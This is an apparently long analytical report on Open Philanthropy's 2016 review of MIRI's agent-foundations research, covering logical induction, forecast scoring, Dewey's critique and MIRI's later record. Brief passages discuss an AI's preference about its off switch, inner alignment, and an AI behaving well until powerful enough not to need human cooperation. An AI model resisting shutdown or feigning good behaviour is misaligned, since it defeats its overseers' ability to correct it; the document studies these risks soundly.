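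Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in an email before the reviews began. Open Philanthropy saw excerpts in advance, and Soares later published them with his replies to the reviewers. Yudkowsky thought progress in AI safety mostly meant understanding the problems more clearly, and he used the off switch as an example. People first thinking about giving an AI system an off switch may joke that holding it could be dangerous. A researcher can go further and ask how to build a system that has no preference about whether anyone presses the switch, a property called utility indifference. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a way to do this. Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein found it failed completely, but Yudkowsky still considered it a lot of progress because anyone who had seen the proposal would know there was a problem to solve.

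Yudkowsky expected the techniques that eventually made AI safe to have "very simple cores". He thought three paragraphs would be enough to explain one, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for five years would believe they could have come up with it themselves. He compared this with Judea Pearl's work on causal models, where the central idea is simple although the proofs about it are complicated.

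External reviewers had to judge how hard each result was to obtain, so the kind of idea Yudkowsky described would have scored badly. But plenty of worthless ideas are easy too, and his argument doesn't distinguish them from valuable ones. His argument also counts against the HOL paper, the one that most impressed its external reviewer. Yudkowsky wrote that a difficult-looking solution from MIRI was a sign that its researchers were "flailing around" in a confusing subject. By that standard, the favourable review is evidence that MIRI's researchers were skilled, but not that their research was useful.

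Soares had a related complaint about how people judged the relevance of MIRI's research. To choose problems, MIRI's researchers imagined designing a safe AI system with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for obstacles they couldn't overcome even then. They generally didn't work backwards from an imagined disaster. Open Philanthropy's advisors mostly considered whether those obstacles would ever arise in the AI systems they expected.

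Soares agreed with much of the advisors' forecast. He thought practical systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that people probably wouldn't understand in any principled way how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. But he was more pessimistic than the advisors about making such systems safe without that understanding. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first, in a shift as large as the one from expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, to deep learning. He guessed that these two disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisors'.

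This is a fair criticism of the ratings for AI safety. An advisor who asks whether research will fit the expected future will undervalue research meant to bring about a different one. But that aim also makes MIRI's task harder, because changing the direction of a whole field is much less likely to succeed than contributing to it.

### Two papers that Soares counted as one result

Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was very compelling alone. He cared about the relationship between them. The method in *Inductive Coherence* respects logical connections between statements, while the one in *Asymptotic Convergence* learns from observed patterns.

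A good reasoner needs both abilities, but MIRI's researchers found that the obvious way to achieve either one ruled out the other. Soares explained why this mattered in the comments on MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Scott Garrabrant, the main author of both papers, had started from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which fails at reasoning about systems like itself. He identified two abilities whose absence might explain the failure, and then noticed this conflict between them.

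Soares considered these steps the impressive part of the work. He thought the reviewers had mostly assessed the easier part that followed, which was showing that some algorithm could have each ability. He said the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* took less than a week.

Soares had made this point before he saw the reviews. In the predictions he sent to Nick Beckstead, he wrote that MIRI found *Asymptotic Convergence* exciting mostly in the context of the other paper, and that he had counted the pair as one of MIRI's five best results. Open Philanthropy counted them as two and had them reviewed separately, so a reviewer who saw only one paper could not have judged the conflict between them.

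Soares reported only that two simple methods didn't combine well, though, which is much weaker than a proof that no method could have both abilities. MIRI soon found a method that had both, logical induction. The value of noticing the conflict therefore depends largely on how much it helped MIRI's researchers find that method.

### How logical induction works

Garrabrant and four colleagues published the result in *Logical Induction* in September 2016, the month after the grant. They treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share, which is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets new prices each day and must buy or sell at those prices. A price of 50 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a probability of one half.

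A slow but reliable process proves theorems one after another, and the reasoner must set sensible prices long before the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and his colleagues defined "sensible" by imagining traders who try to make money from the reasoner's mistakes.

A trader is a computer program that decides each day what to buy and sell. It is efficient if it meets the same limit on running time as the fast programs in *Inductive Coherence*. Nobody knows what its shares are worth while the statements remain unproved, so the definition considers every way of marking statements true or false that fits the proofs so far. Let V_n(w) be the trader's total gain by day n if w is the correct marking. The trader exploits the market if it meets two conditions:

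- There is a fixed sum L such that V_n(w) never falls below −L, on any day and for any marking that fits the proofs so far.
- There is no fixed sum that V_n(w) never exceeds.

The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices, meaning that no such trader with "finite risk tolerance" can earn unlimited profits (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*).

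Both limits on the traders are necessary. Philosophers had long defended ordinary probability theory with a similar test, that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the other person doesn't can always offer such bets, so only someone who knew every logical fact would pass. Garrabrant and his colleagues avoided this by considering only efficient traders. Without a limit on losses, a trader could double its stake after every loss and would eventually come out ahead even if the prices were sensible.

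Suppose the reasoner has to price two statements about a program, one saying that it outputs 0 and the other that it outputs 1. They can't both be true. If the prices are 70 cents and 60 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.30 and will later owe at most $1, for a profit of at least 30 cents. The definition permits a single mistake like this, because the trader's profit is limited. But if a fast program can list endlessly many such pairs, and the reasoner keeps mispricing them, a trader can keep collecting 30 cents. The two prices must therefore eventually total no more than about $1, even for programs that are too slow for anyone to run. *Inductive Coherence* was about this kind of logical connection.

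The same rule makes the reasoner learn from frequencies. Suppose it charges 15 cents a share for "this digit of pi is a 7" on a long series of distant digits, and a tenth of them turn out to be 7s. A trader who sells one share on each of 1,000 digits collects $150 and pays out about $100. The trader can limit its losses by betting only a small part of its money at a time and waiting for answers before betting more. The algorithm in *Asymptotic Convergence* similarly waited for an answer before counting another prediction. To stop such traders from making money forever, the reasoner has to lower its price to about 10 cents. Traders can't keep making money at that price if no efficient program can predict the digits.

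It isn't obvious that anyone can set prices that satisfy the rule for every statement and every efficient trader. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an algorithm can, in roughly these steps:

1. **Satisfy one trader.** Imagine a trader who buys a share when it costs less than 30 cents and sells when it costs more, trading smaller amounts as the price gets closer to 30. At exactly 30 cents, it does nothing. The algorithm can find prices like this for any permitted trader, even one that trades in many shares at once.
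2. **Combine the traders.** The algorithm goes through a list of all the efficient traders and merges their orders into those of one "supertrader", adding more traders each day.
3. **Set the day's prices.** It chooses prices at which the supertrader doesn't want to trade. If any trader on the list could make unlimited profits, the supertrader would share in them. Since the supertrader can't, neither can any of the others.

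"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and his colleagues designed their algorithm to have only two of them, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders can't exploit it. They proved that ten others follow. For example, the reasoner's beliefs become fully consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. No algorithm could have all 17, because some of them contradict one another.

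### How much credit the earlier papers deserve

Logical induction combines the abilities that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* treated separately, which supports Soares's claim that the papers belonged together. It also shows that an easy result can be a step towards a much better one, which a reviewer who judges every step by its difficulty will miss.

But Open Philanthropy did consider logical induction. Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano had both reviewed it, and Open Philanthropy said it would remain substantially uncertain whether the result was more impressive than MIRI's older work until MIRI had written it up. An outside expert later reviewed it favourably, and Open Philanthropy relied on that review in 2017. If the two earlier papers were valuable mainly because they led to logical induction, a funder that gives full credit for the result shouldn't count them again.

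Logical induction also has several of the weaknesses that the reviewers had found in *Inductive Coherence*. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, and the algorithm is very slow because it must compute the trades of more and more traders. Garrabrant and his colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". An advisor had objected that inductive coherence allows a system to be wrongly certain of something today. Logical induction allows this too, because its definition permits any finite number of mistakes. The new result was therefore a much better answer to doubts about MIRI's progress than to doubts about whether the research would make AI safer.

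Soares had a partial reply about relevance. An advisor who reviewed the HOL paper had expected that probabilistic reasoners would avoid Gödel's obstacle. Soares agreed and said that one goal of MIRI's research was to turn such intuitions into mathematics. Logical induction partly did this, since a logical inductor can hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without the usual paradoxes. The result also supported the advisor's reason for thinking the HOL paper's obstacle might not matter in practice.

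### How well Soares predicted the reviews

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares how he thought they would turn out. Soares estimated each paper's chances of being judged "bad", "meh" or "good", and warned that he hadn't thought hard about the numbers. His predictions help test MIRI's position, because someone who understands why reviewers will misjudge a paper should be able to predict what they will think of it.

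A Brier score measures the accuracy of such predictions. It is calculated by taking the difference between the probability the forecaster gave each possible verdict and the outcome (1 if that verdict happened, 0 if it didn't), squaring each difference, and adding the squares. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. Someone who gives each of three verdicts an equal chance always scores 0.67.

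For *Inductive Coherence*, Soares gave "meh" a 60% chance and the other two verdicts 20% each. If the verdict was "meh", his score is 0.2² + (0.6 − 1)² + 0.2² = 0.24. The reviewers didn't use these labels, so the verdicts in this table are this report's interpretation of the external reviews.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Verdict as coded here | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Meh | 0.24 |
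| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Bad | 0.75 |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Good | 1.30 |

The average is about 0.76, slightly worse than an even guess would score. If Soares's percentages had been exactly right, the expected average would have been about 0.54.

Three papers are weak evidence, and the result depends on how one reads the reviews. One reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* suspected that considerable effort would repair its proofs, so rating the paper "meh" is defensible. That rating lowers the average to 0.62, a little better than an even guess. Scoring each of the five external reviews separately, with "bad" for both reviews of *Asymptotic Convergence*, gives about 0.66. Most of the error comes from the HOL paper, which had only one external reviewer.

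Soares was too pessimistic about how the HOL paper would be received. He expected most readers not to understand it, and thought that a few might dismiss it as an attempt to do something Gödel had shown to be impossible. Instead, a specialist understood and admired it. At least one outsider could therefore recognise good technical work by MIRI without long conversations with its staff.

Soares predicted that reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* would complain that it ignored obvious simplifications from online learning, and one of them did. But he also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, or if anyone called that paper's result incorrect. A reviewer found gaps in its proofs, so he was at least partly wrong. The gaps also show that the reviewers' objections were not all a matter of taste, because a proof has to be complete whatever its purpose.

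### Whether MIRI sent the wrong papers

In the discussion below MIRI's appeal, Gregory Lewis, who had first criticised the institute's lack of concrete achievements in 2012, said Open Philanthropy's account made him worry that MIRI's research might not do much to reduce the risk from AI and that it might not be very good. He was more worried about the quality of the research. He thought a field with so many unknowns should try a variety of approaches, but that MIRI still had to pursue its own approach well. He also found the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student harsh.

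Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that a nonprofit could pursue research that neither companies nor universities rewarded. He argued that if it adopted a university's pressure to publish, it would be better off inside one. He added that Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper MIRI submitted that was written for academic readers.

That paper was *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein. It concerns players in a game who learn to predict one another. This requires each player to give some probability to the strategy the other is using, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. The condition is difficult to meet because the other player's strategy may involve predicting the first player. The paper describes a large class of strategies for which players can meet it. A leading conference on uncertainty in AI accepted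 the paper. Soares had told Beckstead that external reviewers had at least a 40% chance of calling it "good", a far higher chance than Soares gave any of the reviewed papers.

Soares said Open Philanthropy had left the paper out because it didn't meet other criteria, which he didn't specify. A favourable review would have made MIRI's mathematical ability look better, but it wouldn't have answered the advisors' doubts about agent foundations. MIRI would also have had difficulty citing it while claiming that outside reviews of single papers were a poor guide to its work.

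Lewis thought MIRI had made a surprising mistake by submitting papers that its own director considered technically unimpressive. Because people already doubted the quality of its research, he thought it should have sent the papers most likely to impress academics. Soares answered that Beckstead had asked for MIRI's most important results, and that MIRI had sent them without expecting outsiders to judge each paper on its own. MIRI also had few papers to choose from, having published only ten on its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. If Soares had been trying to impress reviewers, he might have replaced *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* with the grain of truth paper and one by Andrew Critch on cooperation between programs.

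Soares blamed an honest misunderstanding. He had meant to warn Open Philanthropy that the papers were weak evidence about MIRI's technical work, whoever reviewed them. He believed its staff thought he meant only that the external reviews would be weak evidence. The staff then gave a lot of weight to the internal reviews, which surprised him, and they were surprised by his reaction.

This explanation is plausible, but MIRI had a good opportunity to prevent the problem. Beckstead emailed Soares a list of what the reviewers would assess, and invited him to say if the whole exercise was a waste of time and to suggest a better one. In his published predictions, Soares put low probabilities on praise but didn't clearly object to the process or propose an alternative.

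The mixed verdict may have cost MIRI money. Its autumn appeal raised $589,248, about $160,000 less than its basic target, although later donations made up the difference. Lewis and Soares both thought that Open Philanthropy's assessment might have discouraged other donors, but neither had direct evidence. Lewis also bet Carl Shulman, another effective altruist, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy would not judge MIRI's research more favourably in its next review. Shulman won and had Lewis pay the money to MIRI.

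### Whether the reviewers considered the theory

Some people who shared many of Open Philanthropy's reservations still thought it had judged MIRI's progress too harshly. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) called the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He knew several of MIRI's staff and some doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford. He could believe that the most talented of those students would produce as much as MIRI had, but he thought the wording suggested a much lower standard. He also thought quick progress was harder when laying the foundations of a new field than when filling in the details of an established one. He suspected that the reviewers had concentrated on MIRI's theorems, whereas he cared more about whether it was building a useful theory.

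Jacob Steinhardt, one of the internal reviewers, disagreed. He also cared a great deal about theory, and quoted external reviews to show that other reviewers did too. A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had asked why its conditions were the right ones, and a reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* had questioned whether its setting was a good model of the problem. Both objections would apply however good the proofs were. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the review had been significantly concerned with theory.

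This is the best evidence against the idea that the reviews measured only difficulty. Reviewers can still be wrong about which definitions will prove useful, and they couldn't fairly judge a connection between two papers if they read only one. But they did consider whether MIRI was asking its questions sensibly, and several thought it wasn't.

By the end of the exchange, Cotton-Barratt thought the remaining disagreement was about what to conclude from MIRI's unclear explanations. MIRI might be building a useful theory and explaining it badly, or it might not be building anything useful. He preferred to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, and thought Open Philanthropy was more inclined to suspect that there was little to explain.

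Cotton-Barratt was generous because experience had shown him that MIRI's researchers could be right about something important before they could explain it. They had failed to persuade him that decision theory mattered for AI safety, then succeeded more than a year later. He still counted their failures to explain their ideas against them to some extent, because he thought natural, correct ideas tend to be easier to explain.

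Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, offered a more general defence. She drew on Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who argued that young fields go through a period when researchers disagree about the foundations. One person may start with an idea they can barely put into words, which then becomes an intuition that a few colleagues share. The whole field may take years of research to recognise its value. Salamon thought that AI safety was at an early stage, so researchers shouldn't choose only problems that would be easy to explain afterwards. She and Cotton-Barratt agreed that researchers should work hard to explain whatever they did choose, and he suspected that MIRI wasn't doing enough of this.

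These are reasons to keep funding some ideas that nobody can yet explain well, but they apply to any group with unusual ideas. They support MIRI in particular only if it has shown good judgement before. Cotton-Barratt's experience with decision theory is evidence that it has, although this is one person's account of one case.

### What could have counted against MIRI

Open Philanthropy reported that MIRI had made a stronger prediction than the percentages Soares gave, namely that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If this was true, the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm was almost no evidence about whether MIRI had made such progress.

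Suppose a funder thinks a piece of research has a 50% chance of being valuable. If valuable and worthless research are equally likely to get poor reviews, a poor review should leave that figure unchanged. But if valuable research gets poor reviews 80% of the time and worthless research 95% of the time, a poor review lowers the chance to about 46%. A good review raises it to 80%, because worthless research rarely gets one. So poor reviews are still evidence when the funder expects them, but they can be weak evidence, depending on how much more often worthless research gets them than valuable research does.

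Soares's predictions don't settle this. He expected the grain of truth paper to do much better than the others, so he believed reviewers could recognise impressive mathematics. He also based his forecast for *Inductive Coherence* on reviews the paper had already received from an AI conference. A group whose research was weak would have received the same kind of reviews and could have made the same forecast. MIRI deserves some credit for giving its explanation in advance, but the forecast alone can't show that the explanation was correct.

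Soares named one result that MIRI would have accepted as evidence against its research. He would have been very surprised if an internal reviewer had understood exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood the result, and concluded that it had no bearing on the problem. The internal reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* came fairly close, finding the subject interesting but thinking that the paper didn't address the subject's main difficulty. Soares answered that the reviewer's account of MIRI's motives missed the core of why he cared about these problems. But he had not yet published a full explanation of those motives, so any reviewer would have had difficulty meeting his condition.

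Dewey's 100-hour study was a better test because he already had a background in the same field, and he remained unconvinced. Lewis found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, and wrote that blaming the result on a lack of understanding made MIRI seem more like "a mystical tradition than a research group".

Soares took much of the blame. Dewey had asked which specific failures would occur in advanced AI if its designers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, when he should have explained that MIRI didn't choose its problems that way. Partway through, Dewey wrote a summary that revealed many misunderstandings, and Soares realised he should have been checking Dewey's understanding all along. Some of the 100 hours were therefore wasted, and Dewey's doubts are weaker evidence against the research than they first appear.

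However, the reviews are strong evidence that MIRI couldn't yet explain itself to a sympathetic expert. This was a serious problem for MIRI's plans. Soares wrote in the appeal that most of MIRI's work aimed to seed the field with ideas that might inspire other researchers to build more understandable AI. Those researchers would have to understand the ideas first, and few of them would spend as long trying as Dewey had.

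The remaining test was whether MIRI solved the problems it had set itself. Soares hoped its record would eventually make its mathematical intuitions easier to judge. He had set what he called a very ambitious benchmark, which was to develop by 2020 a full version of AIXI for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Lewis wanted to see good papers, respect from other researchers and contact with industry. None of this could help Open Philanthropy in August 2016. It had talked at length with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers, but it saw no compelling way to find out how much progress MIRI had made apart from the reviews.

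## What MIRI's work led to after 2016

When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it planned to explain its doubts about MIRI's research more fully later. Daniel Dewey, who by then led its work on technical AI safety, published his own views in 2017. He thought there was about a 10% chance that highly reliable agent design would be very helpful, even if researchers developed it fully. MIRI's researchers were much more hopeful, and the next nine years provided some evidence about who was right.

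### Dewey's estimate

Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, began with the most convincing case for the research that he and Holden Karnofsky could put together:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
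3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system pursue the wrong goals, with catastrophic results.
4. Designers should therefore understand reasoning and decision-making thoroughly before they build such a system.

Dewey agreed that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about any advanced system they couldn't describe well enough to trust. He mainly doubted whether MIRI's mathematics would describe the systems people actually built. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in it. AIXI had existed for years without being used this way. A complete theory might also take too much computing power to apply to a practical system, or its concepts might be too far from how the system worked to show how it could fail.

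Dewey also thought that good basic science would have attracted more support from AI researchers. Stuart Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work, and his students were studying how to build AI systems that tolerate correction, so researchers were willing to take up other subjects that MIRI had promoted. Dewey knew of one counterexample in MIRI's work on decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a significant advance in philosophy even though few philosophers championed it. But a few philosophers had studied that work seriously and thought well of it, and he knew of no similar group of AI researchers who admired highly reliable agent design.

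Because of these doubts, he estimated a 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build safe AI, if it matured and there was little other research on the problem. He halved this because he expected other research to solve much of the problem. He favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrated or approved of, an alternative that drew heavily on Paul Christiano's writing. Even a vague understanding of human wishes would be enough for such a system to know that it shouldn't kill its user, and to ask when it was unsure.

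Dewey didn't put his estimate below 10% because MIRI's staff were thoughtful, had a good record on the risks of AI and disagreed with him. He wanted somebody to continue the research, since few other funders would pay for it, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

Dewey's 10% assumes that the research reaches maturity, so it can't directly replace the invented figures in the earlier calculation of the grant's value. Suppose that $100 million would have given the research a 5% chance of maturing in time. Multiplying by his 10% gives a 0.5% chance that it significantly helps. If that help always prevented the catastrophe, and the other assumptions stayed the same, the grant would cost about $270 per death prevented. If it made the difference only one time in ten, the cost would be $2,700, above the $2,000 standard, so someone could accept Dewey's estimate and still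 think the grant was a poor bet.

### The replies to Dewey

Nate Soares replied in the comments that he would put the third step differently. He thought small-looking mistakes early in a design could make the finished system extremely hard to align with its operators' intentions. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares didn't expect ordinary bugs to end the world. He thought that if a careful team failed, it would most likely be because it couldn't build advanced AI at all, or because it could see that its system was misaligned but couldn't work out how to fix it in any reasonable time.

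Another commenter suggested temporal logic as a precedent for useful formal theory. Programs in which several processes use the same data often go wrong because the processes interfere with one another or wait for one another forever. Programmers can use temporal logic to state a requirement exactly, for example that any process that asks for a file will eventually get it, and then check a design against it. Temporal logic doesn't describe the whole program, and MIRI's research might similarly help with part of an AI system. That would avoid some of Dewey's objections to complete theories, but it would be a more modest achievement than MIRI hoped for.

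Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theory, worried that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise. He also argued that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems. For example, logical inductors could be unreliable in much the same ways as machine learning systems. Dewey thought Dai's point had some merit but still found the arguments for Christiano's approach more solid.

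Dai also pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors either had a background in machine learning or favoured safety methods that used it. They may therefore have shared a blind spot, which gives some support to the view that the reviews measured the wrong thing. Another commenter replied that Christiano had pursued MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning, and that it was hard to think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better.

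The deepest disagreement was about how hard the problem was. Christiano gave his own approach roughly even odds of working, and thought MIRI's answer to whether it would work was "obviously not". If MIRI was right about this, even a small chance of success for its own research would have been worth a lot. In the comments on Dewey's essay, neither side found an experiment that would settle the matter, though Dewey suggested a partial test. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has to estimate the results of calculations too long to finish, which is a form of logical uncertainty. Dewey thought MIRI's theory might explain how such a program could fail, but nobody seems to have used it that way.

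### Four different arguments for the same research

Part of the difficulty was that supporters of the research made several different claims about it. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collects the published and informal arguments and sorts them into four groups.

| Argument | What the research would have to provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
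| Incidental utility | Some understanding that is useful for AI safety | It might also speed up the development of dangerous AI |
| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agents and reasoning, even without an exact theory | Other research can clear up confusion too, and inexact ideas may not be enough to make AI safe |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build a safe advanced system from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory may be too costly to use |
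| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly how any advanced system will act | The same objections as for precise specification |

Rice and Manheim used simple logic to distinguish precise specification from prediction. Precise specification requires a theory that lets people understand and predict how at least one advanced AI system will act. Prediction requires a theory that does this for all advanced AI systems, including those whose inner workings nobody understands.

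This difference matters because developers now build AI systems by deep learning. A theory that covers only one carefully designed system is useful only if developers build that system. A theory that covers every system would also apply to deep learning systems, but it would be much harder to find. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who justified the research on the grounds of prediction, although John Wentworth, a safety researcher outside MIRI, did. MIRI's staff mostly justified it on the grounds of deconfusion.

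Incidental utility is the easiest of the four to defend, and it is enough to justify some funding. The other three are arguments for making the research the top priority in AI safety, so their supporters must also show that work on making machine learning safe is unlikely to succeed. Rice and Manheim thought that most people in the debate saw value in pursuing several approaches at once. Open Philanthropy had given a similar reason for the grant, saying it wanted more variety in the field.

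*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) addresses one of MIRI's problems, the gap between an agent's mathematical description and the physical machine that implements it. But it calls MIRI's agenda "highly speculative" because MIRI wanted to solve old puzzles about self-reference before making AI risk more manageable. The paper's safety method, which lets people force an agent to switch itself off, builds on Stuart Armstrong's work on indifference. Yudkowsky had used an early version of Armstrong's idea as an example of valuable progress that looks easy, and its later use suggests he had some reason to think that simple ideas would last.

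### The research MIRI kept private

Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant partly because it thought MIRI's research might improve, in part through its new machine learning agenda. MIRI barely mentioned that agenda in its later accounts of its history. Jessica Taylor, the only MIRI researcher with much practical experience of machine learning when Open Philanthropy investigated, left in 2017. That year, MIRI (2017) announced that it was exploring new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations.

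*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) explained the aims of this new programme but not its technical content, which MIRI had decided to keep private by default. Deep learning relies on gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a system's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. People can produce a capable system this way without understanding how it works. MIRI wanted to develop an alternative that was as widely applicable but that people could understand. Its staff were writing software to test their ideas, so for the first time MIRI could make good use of engineers as well as an unusual kind of mathematician.

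Soares said the purpose of all this work was deconfusion, which he defined as becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As a ten-year-old he couldn't make sense of the fact that infinity plus eight is still infinity, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty he could, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts and passed them on. He thought people were similarly confused about what it meant to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

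He acknowledged that most outsiders would expect the new research to have no practical use, and that MIRI could offer few demonstrations to change their minds. He also wrote that none of the staff expected it to "die soon". He added that anyone who disliked logical induction would probably dislike the new work too.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the programme had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope for it to make it their main work, partly because they thought it was moving too slowly to be ready before advanced AI arrived. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others turned to different experiments. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, over four times its 2015 spending.

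MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure plainly. But Soares didn't know whether the cause was a flawed theory, poor execution or the difficulty of the subject, and because the work was private, outsiders had even less chance of finding out. The failure is also some evidence against agent foundations, since Soares had described the new programme as a different way of attacking the same sort of problem. That evidence isn't decisive, because MIRI was trying to replace the main method of modern AI, and a theory could be useful without achieving that.

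### What agent foundations produced

MIRI continued its work on agent foundations. In its 2020 update, MIRI singled out two pieces of theory. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a way to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. At least one of the pieces Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read, an unfinished draft, also grew into a paper that Kosoy and Appel published in the *Journal of Applied Logics*.

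Soares had hoped to have, by 2020, a full version of AIXI for an agent that is part of its own world, but none of this work provided one. The update didn't claim otherwise, and called MIRI's recent concrete progress disappointing. In 2021 and 2022 the agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI didn't try to expand it.

Logical induction has influenced other theoretical work. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, used it in 2020 to argue for a different view of how rational beliefs should change. But nobody seems to have used it to design or check a leading AI system. In August 2026, people discussing Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on AI alignment research, again raised the question of what agent foundations had achieved. One of them, who had contributed an important early result on cooperation between programs, thought the field had little connection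 to the AI systems people were building. He called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left open whether it deserved money.

Its defenders replied that many subjects had looked hopelessly messy until somebody found a simple theory, as Newton did for motion and Darwin for living things. They also pointed out that only a few people had tried to find such a theory of intelligence, while a vast number had worked on deep learning. That is a fair reason not to give up on the subject, but it would be a better argument for MIRI's research if ten more years of work had produced a partial success that people outside the field could use.

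Inner alignment is probably the closest thing to such a success. The idea is that developers who train a system to do well on some measure may end up with one that pursues a different goal. Soares compared this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. In 2018 MIRI listed a forthcoming paper on the subject, by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, among the results of its agent foundations work. By 2020 Hubinger was using inner alignment as one of four tests to compare 11 proposals for building safe AI, many of them meant for machine learning.

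This counts against the view that agent foundations had nothing to offer deep learning researchers. However, the benefit was a clear statement of a problem, which researchers could use without logical induction or any of the other mathematics the reviewers had read. This is a better fit for Open Philanthropy's expectation that MIRI would be useful in hard-to-predict ways than for MIRI's case for its theorems.

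### Ten years of deep learning

In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisors agreed most strongly that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. Halfway through that period, developers use deep learning to build the most capable AI systems, including large language models, and no rival method is close. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes these systems' abilities as still growing exponentially and reports possible signs that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

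MIRI's expectations moved the same way. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of its researchers estimated when AI would match general human abilities. The median estimate was nine years, or about 2032, though one researcher expected it to take 52. The condition in the advisors' forecast therefore looks much more likely to come true than it did in 2016. The conclusion they said would follow also looks right so far, since developers have spent a decade building increasingly powerful systems without using MIRI's mathematics.

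MIRI could reply that this is what it feared. Soares had hoped that basic research would lead people to build something easier to understand, and that hasn't happened. But this doesn't show that deep learning is safe, and if Soares was right about the danger, people may come to regret that nobody found an alternative.

The evidence on safety is mixed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* finds that more capable models follow their developers' specifications better, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, also from early 2026, argues that some older worries don't apply to language models and that aligning very powerful AI may not be extraordinarily hard. But it offers a guess that only 10–20% of the work is done, and expresses doubt that researchers will finish in time.

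Dewey's preferred alternative has held up better than MIRI's agenda. As he expected, developers train language models on human writing and on human judgements of the models' answers, and this has made the models easier to direct than many people had feared. He also predicted that if a lack of basic theory was dangerous, some of the resulting problems would appear early, in systems too weak to cause a disaster. Researchers can't yet know whether the worst problems will appear early, because an AI system might behave well until it was powerful enough not to need people's cooperation.

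### MIRI's return to persuasion

In 2013 MIRI had given up most of its public outreach to concentrate on research, but ten years later it reversed that decision. Its 2024 strategy update, written by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and communication ahead of research. MIRI now thought technical work was very unlikely to prevent human extinction in time. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people, or at least to build the legal and technical means to halt it later.

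Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed. She thought research was still the institute's greatest strength and that technical evidence would do more than public argument to persuade regulators and AI companies.

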